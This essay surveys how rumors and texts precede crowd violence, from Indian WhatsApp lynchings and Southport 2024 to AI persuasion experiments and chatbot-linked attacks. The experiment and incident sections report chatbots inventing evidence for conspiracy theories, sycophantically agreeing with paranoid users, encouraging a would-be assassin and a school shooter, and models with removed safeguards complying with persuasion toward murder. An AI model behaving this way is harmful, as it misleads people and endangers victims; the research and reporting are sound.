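These rumors are harder to trace than those of 1789, because WhatsApp encrypts private messages so that even the company can't read them. Most of what is known comes from police and reporters who asked questions after an attack. They could often establish that the warnings had circulated locally, but rarely that a particular attacker had received one. People also panicked about kidnappers before telephones existed. In 1750, Parisians rioted over rumors that the police were abducting children, and killed a police agent.

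In July 2018 WhatsApp cut the number of chats to which users in India could forward a message at once from about 250 to five. It extended the limit to the rest of the world in January 2019 and reported that forwarding had fallen by about a quarter. In April 2020 it limited users to one chat at a time when forwarding a message that had already been forwarded many times, and reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70 percent.

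Those figures count messages, not attacks. Killings seem to have become rarer after the summer of 2018, but the police were also making arrests, and newspapers were reporting that the warnings were false. WhatsApp introduced the limit across India at once, which left no similar region without it for comparison. Kidnapping rumors led to another wave of mob attacks in northern India in the summer of 2019. In April 2020 a mob in Palghar, Maharashtra, killed two Hindu holy men and their driver after rumors about thieves and child kidnappers.

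An epidemic model suggests why the limit might have helped only a little. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Philipe Melo and colleagues (2019) simulated forwarding limits using data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and found that the limits slowed messages considerably but the most contagious ones still reached most of the network. In the model of the French riots, a forwarding limit lowers β, but the message keeps spreading if the reproduction number stays above 1. A delay could still save lives if the police use the time to reach the village.

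### Mandalay and the army's campaign

On 30 June 2014 a report appeared online that the Muslim owner of a tea shop in Mandalay, Myanmar, had raped a Buddhist employee. Ashin Wirathu, a nationalist monk with a large following, shared the accusation on Facebook. A crowd gathered at the tea shop the next evening, and over the following days rioters killed two men, one Muslim and one Buddhist. The government later announced that the woman had admitted inventing the story for money.

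The sequence is about as clear as in any case of this kind. The accusation named a place, a famous man passed it on, and a crowd went there within about a day. What ended the riot is less clear. Officials tried to contact Facebook, got no answer in time and blocked the site in Mandalay. The violence died down, and some people involved credited the block, but the authorities also imposed a curfew at about the same time. The block is also weaker evidence than the Facebook outages in Germany, which were caused by technical faults unrelated to the violence, because officials imposed it in response to the riot, when the violence might have been about to subside anyway.

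Three years later, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Marzuki Darusman, who led a United Nations inquiry, told reporters in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role". The inquiry's report that August more cautiously called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hatred, and recommended an independent investigation of how far posts had led to violence.

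The caution was justified, because soldiers under orders carried out much of the killing and burning. Years of hateful posts may have made the campaign popular, and perhaps made soldiers more willing to carry it out, but nobody has measured either effect. Facebook conceded in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

Researchers who trace only the rumors that end in bloodshed will miss cases like one from September 2017. According to *The New York Times*, Myanmar's military intelligence used Facebook to warn Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack on 11 September, and to warn Muslims of an attack by Buddhists. Both groups were already frightened, and the messages spread widely, but the day seems to have passed without a major riot.

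### A false name in Southport

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, killing three girls and injuring ten other people. Within hours, posts blamed the attack on a nonexistent suspect, described as a Muslim asylum seeker named "Ali Al-Shakati".

| Date and time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 29 July, 11:47 | Police receive the first call about the attack |
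| 29 July, 16:49 | A post on X gives the false name |
| 29 July, evening | The website Channel3Now repeats it |
| 30 July, about midday | Merseyside Police announce that the name is wrong |
| 30 July, about 19:45 | A crowd attacks police near Southport's mosque |
| 31 July | Disorder reaches London, Hartlepool and other towns |
| 1 August | A judge lets the media name the suspect, Axel Rudakubana |
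| 3–4 August | The worst weekend of riots, including an attempt to burn a hotel housing asylum seekers near Rotherham |
| 7 August | Thousands of counter-demonstrators turn out, and few rioters appear |

Channel3Now looked like the site of an American television station. BBC reporters traced it to people in several countries, including Pakistan, and concluded that it was a business making money from crime news. They found no evidence of the link to the Russian state that some commentators had suspected. Police in Lahore arrested a man connected with the site, who reportedly said he had copied the claim from social media. A court released him for lack of evidence.

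Some researchers have suspected that Channel3Now used AI to produce its articles. This is plausible for a small site that published so much, but no public evidence shows that AI wrote the article about Southport. The false name was already on X, so an AI could at most have repeated it in the style of a news report. That may still have helped the rumor spread, since some people who would distrust an anonymous post will believe a news site.

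The fullest account of how far the story spread is the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by British members of parliament. It gives three very different figures:

- People saw the false name 420,000 times.
- The name had a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion, a figure based on the followers of the accounts and pages where it appeared.
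- False or unfounded claims of any kind about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August.

The second figure is about 4,000 times the first and equals a fifth of the world's population, so it is very weak evidence of who read anything. The third includes repeat views, views from abroad and views after the rioting began. Marc Owen Jones, the researcher who supplied it, had counted at least 27 million impressions by 30 July. If the two counts are comparable, most of the views came after the first riot, when the riots were drawing people to the subject.

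The platforms also promoted the name. X listed it among its trending topics in the UK, and TikTok suggested it as a search. TikTok told the committee that it had removed the suggestion the same evening and the search result the next day. X relies partly on user-written notes to correct misleading posts, but a campaign group found such notes on only about one (0.1 percent) of 1,060 posts by five prominent accounts.

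### Why the riots outlasted the correction

The police denial came about 19 hours after the 16:49 post and nearly eight hours before the first riot. Unlike the villagers of Bugesera, anyone in Southport with a phone could have read the denial in time.

The official information was incomplete, however. By 30 July the police had said that the suspect was born in Cardiff, and the media had widely reported it. But British law prevented the police from naming a suspect under 18, and restricted what else they could reveal before a trial. Because Muslims were in danger, the police and prosecutors discussed whether to disclose information about his religious background, but they did not release it. The Home Affairs Committee's *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) concluded that the shortage of official facts had left room for false claims to spread. People who had heard only that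 the name was wrong could still assume that the suspect was an asylum seeker, and even those who knew where he was born could assume that he was a Muslim.

Belief in the rumor can't explain the worst weekend of riots, which came after the country learned the suspect's real name on 1 August. His birthplace had by then been public for at least two days. Rioters in Rotherham or Hull did not need to believe anything in particular about Southport. They could be angry about immigration in general, or want a fight with the police, and they had seen on the news that other towns were rioting. People who blamed immigration could also treat the correction as a minor detail, because the killer's parents had come from Rwanda.

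HMICFRS's *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, the police inspectorate's statement on its May 2025 report, fits this explanation. The inspectors found no conclusive evidence that any group or network had planned and coordinated the disorder. They thought those who incited people to take part were mostly disaffected individuals, influencers or groups. The violence was mainly unrelated to ideology, according to About Manchester (2025), a local news site reporting the same findings. England's Children's Commissioner interviewed 14 children charged over the riots, and many spoke of curiosity, excitement and dislike of the police. Few seemed to have been moved by false claims online. But the sample is small, and children awaiting punishment might not admit to racist motives.

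The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee went further, reporting "overwhelming evidence" that online activity had "played a key part in driving the unrest and violence". The evidence is stronger that online activity helped people gather than that the false name made them violent. People organized through social media and closed groups on Telegram and WhatsApp, and would have found it harder to gather without them. The claim that the name made people violent rests mainly on how many saw it and how soon a riot followed. A witness from a migrants' charity told the committee that X was only the messenger and should not be blamed.

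The same gap exists even for explicit incitement. On the evening of 29 July, Lucy Connolly, a childminder from Northampton, wrote on X that she didn't care if people set fire to hotels full of asylum seekers. The post had about 310,000 views before she deleted it after roughly three and a half hours. Six days after she posted it, rioters tried to burn the hotel near Rotherham. No public evidence shows that they had read her post. A court jailed Connolly for stirring up racial hatred, an offence that did not require proof that anyone had acted on her words.

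### Would they have rioted anyway?

Tracing a rumor can show that a text came before the violence and that many people saw it, but not what those people would have done without it. If rumors only justify violence that people already want, as Mercier argues, the Southport posts would still have come before the riots.

The Dublin riot of November 2023 offers a limited comparison. A man stabbed three children and a care worker outside a school, and people rioted in the city that evening. Online claims that the suspect was foreign were close to the truth in this case, since he was born in Algeria and had become an Irish citizen. A riot of this kind therefore doesn't need a false story, though it may well need a story that blames immigrants.

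A story does not always lead to violence. Before 7 August 2024, a list of immigration lawyers' offices and advice centers to attack that evening spread on Telegram. It gave places and a time, which made it far more specific than the false name, and newspapers had reported it across the country. Thousands of police officers were ready, courts had begun jailing rioters, and counter-demonstrators filled the streets. Almost nobody attacked. People who had hoped to join a crowd could see that none would form and that they had a good chance of going to prison if they attacked.

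On 26 May 2025 a driver hit more than 100 people at a football victory parade in Liverpool, and rumors of terrorism began at once. Merseyside Police, the force that had dealt with Southport, announced within about two hours that they had arrested a 53-year-old white British man. No riot followed. The speed of the statement may have prevented one, but so may its content, which left people looking for an immigrant to blame with nobody to attack. In Southport, an equally fast and complete statement would have described a teenager born in Cardiff to Rwandan parents, and nobody knows whether that would have kept the crowd away from the mosque.

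## Controlled experiments: how far AI-written text changes minds

We can't observe what would have happened in the summer of 2024 if a false name for the Southport attacker hadn't spread. In an experiment, researchers can estimate a text's effect by choosing at random who receives it and comparing them with people who don't. But no responsible researcher would hand out texts that might start a riot, so experiments have measured milder outcomes, mostly opinions.

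### A radio drama in Rwanda

The experiment closest to the historical cases took place in Rwanda ten years after the genocide. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) tested *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a radio soap opera produced by a nongovernmental organization to promote reconciliation. In it, two communities quarrel over land and government favors until one attacks the other, and a young couple from opposite sides start a peace movement. The characters never mention Hutu or Tutsi, because the authorities would have censored it.

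Paluck sorted 12 communities into six similar pairs and randomly chose one community in each pair to hear *Musekeweya*. The other heard a soap opera about health and AIDS. In each community, 40 adults gathered once a month for a year to listen to four episodes over drinks.

The drama barely changed what listeners believed. For example, it taught that mass violence builds up gradually, but listeners were no more likely than the other group to think so. Many people had memories that contradicted the lesson, and one said that in 1994 the violence fell on them "like a sudden rain". The drama did change listeners' sense of how people behave and ought to behave. After a year of *Musekeweya*, someone who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of advising their children to marry within their own group had about a 40 percent chance. Listeners were also more likely to think that people should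 speak up when they disagree. Beliefs and norms are hard to separate here, since "we should keep quiet" could express either.

Paluck also observed how people behaved. At the end of the year, each community received a stereo and had to decide who would look after it. In the health groups, someone usually proposed giving it to the local authorities, and everyone agreed. The *Musekeweya* groups argued more. Researchers recorded seven dissenting opinions in those six groups and one in the six health groups. The numbers are small, and two of the six pairs showed no difference, but the participants thought the research was over and had little reason to put on an act for the researchers.

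These results fit the idea that broadcasts work partly by creating common knowledge, since people who listen together also see how their neighbors react. Paluck compares this with the genocide, citing research that many killers lacked strong personal prejudice and acted because authorities, peers and the media made killing seem appropriate. Still, results from a drama about peace can't show that a drama about war would work equally well.

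Her findings also suggest a weakness in most experiments with AI, which measure the private opinions of people sitting alone at a screen. If a text leads a crowd to violence mainly by changing what people expect of one another, these experiments could miss most of its effect.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the experiments below they were output-only systems, meaning they could only write to the participants.

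The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025. It reports three experiments in Britain with 76,977 participants in total. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue. The statements covered 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The effect of a conversation is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

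On average, the AI moved people's views by about 9 points. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved them by 6 points, and a conversation with the same model added 3 more. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in the main training | 1.6 |
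| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the later training that developers use to shape how a model behaves. Post-training therefore mattered more than size. Help from the second model also made Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models in the study, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could probably make a small model this persuasive in the same way.

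Tailoring messages to each participant had a small effect, which counts against the common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting their personal data. But the researchers gave the models only participants' opinions and facts such as age, gender and party. The leaflet against the Liberal leader in Bugesera exploited a local feud, and nobody has tested how persuasive an AI would be with that kind of local knowledge.

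A companion study in *Nature*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested chatbots on voters before real elections. In the American part, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024 (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained a month later. The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). On a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits.

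The results probably differed because most Americans had known for years what they thought of Trump, while few had thought much about psychedelics. People have no settled opinion about something that happened an hour ago, so a false report about it could well move them further than any of these chatbots did.

Vargiu and Nai point out that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Shifts in votes can't be compared directly with shifts on a rating scale, so it helps to test ads and chatbots in the same experiment. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, with seven models and 19,145 participants. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, a real campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20. On the minimum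 wage, a technical fault showed people a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers used an adjusted figure from an earlier study, which gave 6 points for the video and 14 for the chatbots.

The videos lasted a minute at most, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words, so the chatbots may have done better partly because they had more time to persuade people. Many people would have stopped reading if they had not been paid to take part.

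Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in Chen and colleagues' tests, and xAI's Grok 4 was the least. Telling the models to use information made Claude more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 points to 11. People's opinions shifted most in conversations where the AI urged them to do something, such as sign a petition. They shifted no further in conversations with more sources and numbers than in those with fewer. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so a model may have urged action mainly when people were already changing their minds. Even so, the evidence that chatbots persuade by supplying facts looks weaker than it did in 2025.

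### Persuasion and accuracy

The more persuasive a model was in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the less accurate it tended to be. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The researchers estimate that a model with every advantage they tested would shift people's views by 16 points, or by 26 points among those who disagreed at the start, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

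This seems more likely to happen because a model makes more mistakes when it has to produce many claims than because falsehoods persuade better than the truth. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate ones made a model more persuasive. They also told one model to make up information, which did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

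There are true points to make on either side of most political issues, but the forger of the Nairobi fax had to use a falsehood because there was no real evidence of the plot the fax described.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Both the Nairobi fax and the *Protocols* alleged a secret plot, so experiments on conspiracy theories are more comparable to these cases than experiments on the minimum wage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then discussed the theory with an AI that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were classified as false in a fact-check.

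The first of four studies used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Participants' belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be due to chance. The second study used the standard GPT-4o and produced similar results. The model's safeguards made almost no difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations.

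| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

The last three models were allowed to invent evidence. Claude invented about half as much as Grok and changed people's views at least as much, which also suggests that the falsehoods did not make the difference.

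Participants could not easily tell when the AI was misleading them, which counts somewhat against Mercier's view that people are hard to fool. In the first study, they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than those against, and their trust in AI grew more after the AI had misled them. But they had picked theories they already found half-believable, so they may have responded this way partly because they enjoyed being told their suspicions were right.

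Some people changed their minds much more than the average. In the first study, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. The truth may therefore have an advantage in changing minds completely, but 7 percent is still a lot of people if a chatbot has millions of users. One participant in the second study suspected, with a confidence of 49 out of 100, that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power and raised the rating to 99.

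### Corrections

Everyone the AI had argued into a theory then learned that it had misled them, and had a second conversation in which it rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. The belief of the participant who had worried about chemicals ended at 10.

The correction was made under ideal conditions. It reached everyone within minutes, through the same channel as the falsehood, and the source confessed. The Southport police took 19 hours to issue their statement, and people were free to ignore it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the rebuttal from that of the confession, which by itself gave participants good reason to disregard everything the source had told them.

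Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried to correct conspiracy theories about attacks that had just happened, which is harder because little evidence is available to refute them. All the participants already believed such a theory. The first experiment, with 472 people, began three days after a gunman shot at Trump in July 2024. The second, with 1,042, began six days after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A conversation with an AI reduced belief by about 7 points compared with a conversation about something else, and by about 6 points compared with a written list of the known facts.

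After the attack on Trump, the AI had few facts to offer, so it relied more on urging caution and asking people what evidence would change their minds. This is encouraging because officials also usually know little in the first hours. But 7 points is a modest change, and a riot can start sooner than these experiments did. The first experiment began three days after the shooting, while the crowd in Southport gathered little more than a day after the stabbings.

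It was unclear whether the benefits extended to later events. Two months after the first attack on Trump, participants who had talked to the AI about it were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on his life. In the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan a few weeks later.

### Telling a model to be truthful

In their third study, the researchers who had used AI to promote conspiracy theories told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This reduced its effect when promoting the theories by roughly two-thirds, but left its effect when arguing against them about the same. In 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model never really did so and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest,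 it argued for the theory with about 64 percent of its usual effect.

It kept that much of its effect by choosing true facts that sounded suspicious and leaving out the context. Bismarck edited the Ems telegram in the same way. Fact-checkers who check such a text claim by claim will find little to object to.

A propagandist who writes the instructions can leave this one out. The stronger protection is a model that refuses to mislead people whatever its instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came close to this in the fourth study. When told to promote the theory, it did so in only 21 percent of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. The other three models in that study complied about nine times in ten or more, so GPT-5.2's behavior was technically possible in early 2026 but far from standard.

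### From opinions to actions

In the same study, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of participants who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguing for the theory had little effect. The largest increase was 9 points, with Claude, and it could have been due to chance.

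People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, perhaps because sharing nonsense can damage their reputation. If so, an AI that persuades people one at a time may not lead many of them to spread the claims. However, these were imaginary posts to the general public. The kidnapping warnings in India went to family and friends on WhatsApp, where a mistaken warning does the sender little harm.

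*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people that measured actions as well as opinions. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but effects on opinions did not correlate with effects on actions. Supplying information had worked for changing opinions, but it was less effective at prompting action than any of eight other strategies.

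*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with a professional canvassing firm in an experiment on charitable giving. The AI was told to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, and it was more persuasive than the firm. The historical propagandists were often professionals too, so AI might now equal them at getting strangers to do something small.

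Because opinions and actions moved independently, the changes in belief in the other studies are a poor guide to what people would do, and could overstate or understate it. Signing a petition takes a few seconds and carries no risk, whereas rioters may be imprisoned or hurt and usually want others with them before they act.

### Will a model argue for violence?

The risk of an AI inciting people depends partly on whether it will try to persuade them. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested this by telling models to persuade a simulated user, played by another AI so that no real people were exposed to the results. Of the 600 claims tested, 100 endorsed plainly terrible acts such as murder or torture. A third AI judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade, and agreed with human judges 84 percent of the time.

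GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of the 100 cases involving terrible acts. When the researchers asked it to help commit the same acts, it refused every time. Its developers had evidently trained it to recognize requests for help with a crime, but not requests to talk someone else into one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade the user in about 30 percent of cases, while a few models, including OpenAI's o3, almost always refused. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o complied nearly every time.

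FAR.AI, the research organization that ran the test, informed the developers and reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that newer versions of all three companies' models made far fewer attempts. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They found that the latest GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

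A model that refuses to argue for murder can still produce the kind of text that has preceded murder. Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories in 97 percent of conversations when told to. The warning on Radio Rwanda reported a plot but did not call for violence, so a safeguard that checks for such calls would probably have let it through.

In all these tests, someone had told the AI to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, without that instruction. The model argued for 23 percent of the conspiracy theories and none of the terrible acts. After further training on truthful arguments about harmless subjects, it argued for 59 percent of the conspiracy theories and 4 percent of the terrible acts, still without being told to persuade. When the researchers instead trained it on deliberately malicious answers, it argued for 82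 percent of the terrible acts.

Training a model to sell shoes might therefore make it slightly more likely to argue for worse things. But this result comes from one small model, and 4 percent is four topics out of 100. Nobody has shown that a leading model urges people to violence without some prompting.

### Measuring what an experiment can't do

These experiments mostly measured the opinions of paid volunteers a few minutes after they had read a text. None of them measured violence, and researchers can't ethically test whether a text leads people to commit it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked about support for political violence after Kirk's murder, and found that talking to the AI made no difference. But support was already low, at about 12 on their scale, so it had little room to fall.

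Even the largest study, with 76,977 participants, would probably miss a very rare violent reaction. If a text would move one reader in a million to kill, a sample that size would have only about a 7 percent chance of including such a reader. The participants were also paid volunteers, who are probably less likely than most people to react that way, and they were not living through a civil war.

Several indirect designs could still narrow the gap. For example, researchers could give corrections to a random selection of tense towns and count attacks in police records. An AI could supply the corrections cheaply, in conversation, and within hours. But riots are rare, so the study would have to be large. If 5 percent of towns would otherwise have had a riot and corrections prevented half of them, researchers would need about 900 towns in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

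Paluck's design would also work with AI-written text on a harmless local dispute. Groups would read or hear the text together and discuss it, and researchers would then ask each person what they think their neighbors approve of. Comparing their answers with those of people who read the same text alone would show how much of the effect depends on being in a group.

Researchers could test the fear of attack in a game played for small sums of money. Each of two groups could pay to destroy some of the other's money, and some players would receive an unverified warning that the other group is about to strike. Researchers could measure how many people strike first because of a warning they mostly doubt, and how quickly a correction has to arrive to stop them. People may risk a few dollars more readily than their lives, so the game would be better for comparing warnings and corrections than for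 predicting how many people would join a real attack.

An AI company could make its chatbot refuse to promote conspiracy theories in a randomly chosen half of a country's regions, then extend the change to the rest six months later. Researchers could compare hate crimes in the two halves during those six months. WhatsApp could have staggered its forwarding limit in India in the same way, but did not.

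## Deployed AI systems: what incident records show so far

No company has published the results of an experiment like that, so evidence about AI-written text outside the laboratory comes from courts, police, reporters and the companies' own reports. As of early December 2026, no court or official inquiry appears to have traced crowd violence to AI-written text. The evidence is better for individuals who planned or carried out attacks after long conversations with a chatbot. A chat log shows exactly which words reached the person and when, which nobody can know about a leaflet in Bugesera.

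### The crossbow at Windsor Castle

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found a masked 19-year-old, Jaswant Singh Chail, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offenses, one under the Treason Act, and was sentenced to nine years in custody and five on licence (Lee, *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years*, 2023).

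Chail had been talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on an AI app called Replika. The judge set out the chronology in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023):

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the year | Chail conceives the plan to kill the Queen |
| February–April | He applies to the armed forces and a police force, partly to get close to the royal family |
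| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika |
| 11 December | He expects to die, and Sarai replies that his purpose is to live |
| 17 December | He tells Sarai that his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
| 22 December | Sarai reassures him about acting earlier than planned |
| 25 December | He enters the castle grounds and surrenders |

Chail had planned to kill the Queen for most of a year, and had owned the crossbow for 23 days, before he first wrote to the chatbot Sarai, so neither the idea nor the weapon came from it. The judge, Hilliard, found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas but had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill.

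The chatbot, Sarai, may have strengthened Chail's resolve. When he told it his purpose on 17 December, it replied "that's very wise", according to the prosecution's account, as reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Two psychiatrists who disagreed about whether he was psychotic both thought the chatbot could have encouraged him. The one treating him thought his loneliness and depression had made him especially vulnerable to it. Chail told this psychiatrist that the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motive.

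Yet the chatbot, Sarai, also seems to have helped end the attack. Chail told police two months later that while hiding in the grounds he had remembered Sarai's words that his purpose was to live, and had come out to surrender. A defendant has good reason to tell such a story, but the judge accepted it. Without Sarai, Chail might have stayed at home, or he might have stayed in hiding until the Queen appeared, so it is hard to be sure whether the conversations made a killing more or less likely.

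### Tumbler Ridge

In Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her brother, who was 11, on 10 February 2026. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the secondary school before killing herself. She had used ChatGPT, and survivors, victims' relatives and the provincial government are suing its maker, OpenAI.

OpenAI tried to keep the chat logs secret, but on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of them, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Five days later the plaintiffs filed a new complaint quoting the logs. According to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT engaged with the shooter's fantasies of mass violence for more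 than a year. It allegedly advised her on firearms and avoiding detection, wrote a mock news story based on her wish to kill, and told her that killing enough people would make her "infamous".

If these quotations are accurate, ChatGPT offered both practical help and encouragement, up to the day of the attack. But the plaintiffs chose the passages to support their lawsuit, and no court has yet decided what effect ChatGPT's replies had.

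According to Mother Jones (2026), doctors had hospitalized Van Rootselaar against her will, she spent a lot of time with violent material online, and police had once taken guns from her home and later returned them, though she didn't use those guns in the attack. American prosecutors have also charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice and agreed to livestream the attack. If the allegations are true, a person was encouraging Van Rootselaar during the same period as the chatbot, and separating the two influences will be very hard.

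Unlike in the historical cases, the company behind the text could read the replies. Radio Rwanda had no way of knowing which of its listeners were preparing for violence. According to Newsday (2026), OpenAI's monitoring flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", and the company considered telling the police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold. OpenAI banned her, and she opened a second account. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026).

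ChatGPT could have refused to discuss killing people, or OpenAI could have called the police in June even if ChatGPT had written exactly the same things. The call might have done more to prevent the shooting, because police could also have looked at everything else in her life. But they already knew about some of it and had not prevented the attack.

If a school shooting counts as mass violence, Tumbler Ridge is the closest thing yet to a documented case linked to AI-written text. For now, the evidence for that link comes mainly from the plaintiffs' complaint. The coroner's inquest will examine AI's role, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), and may produce an official finding.

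### Information, agreement and coincidence

Mother Jones counted only a few such attacks as of April 2026. In three of the others, what the chatbot is known to have supplied was mostly information:

- In Las Vegas in January 2025, a suicidal veteran who blew up a Tesla outside a Trump hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives and surveillance.
- At Florida State University that April, a gunman killed two people and injured six. The suspect's logs include a basic question about operating a shotgun, which ChatGPT answered about three minutes before the shooting began.
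- In Finland that May, a boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school after making hundreds of queries over nearly four months.

Information can help someone kill without changing what he wants, as with the license number that RTLM read out. It helps less if he could easily have found it elsewhere. OpenAI made this point about the Las Vegas case, saying that ChatGPT had given only publicly available information and had added warnings. A threat assessment expert told Mother Jones that getting technical answers from a chatbot also gives insecure people a feeling of power. If so, the same answer from a search engine might do less harm.

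In August 2025, a disturbed man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself. A lawsuit over the killing alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid beliefs, including the belief that his mother had tried to poison him. Similar fears of attack precede many riots, though this one concerned a single household. Like the woman in the valley who hears five copies of one report, a man who tells a chatbot about a plot and gets agreement may feel that he has found a second witness, even though the chatbot's only information about the plot came from him.

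These cases don't show that chatbots make attacks more common. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users by the spring of 2026, about a tenth of the world's population. Even if it had no effect on anyone, about one attacker in ten would be a user, and more in rich countries. Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones that dangerous cases involving chatbots are increasing, but chatbot use is increasing too.

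A better test would compare people who use different versions of the same chatbot. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much. If conversations about harming others went further during those days than in the weeks before and after, the chatbot's agreeableness would be a likely cause. Only OpenAI could check this. Actual attacks are probably too rare to show up in such a short period.

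### Crowds and false pictures

Most of the AI material that officials and fact-checkers identified in the crowd events of 2026 was pictures and video, so these events are weak evidence about the effects of text.

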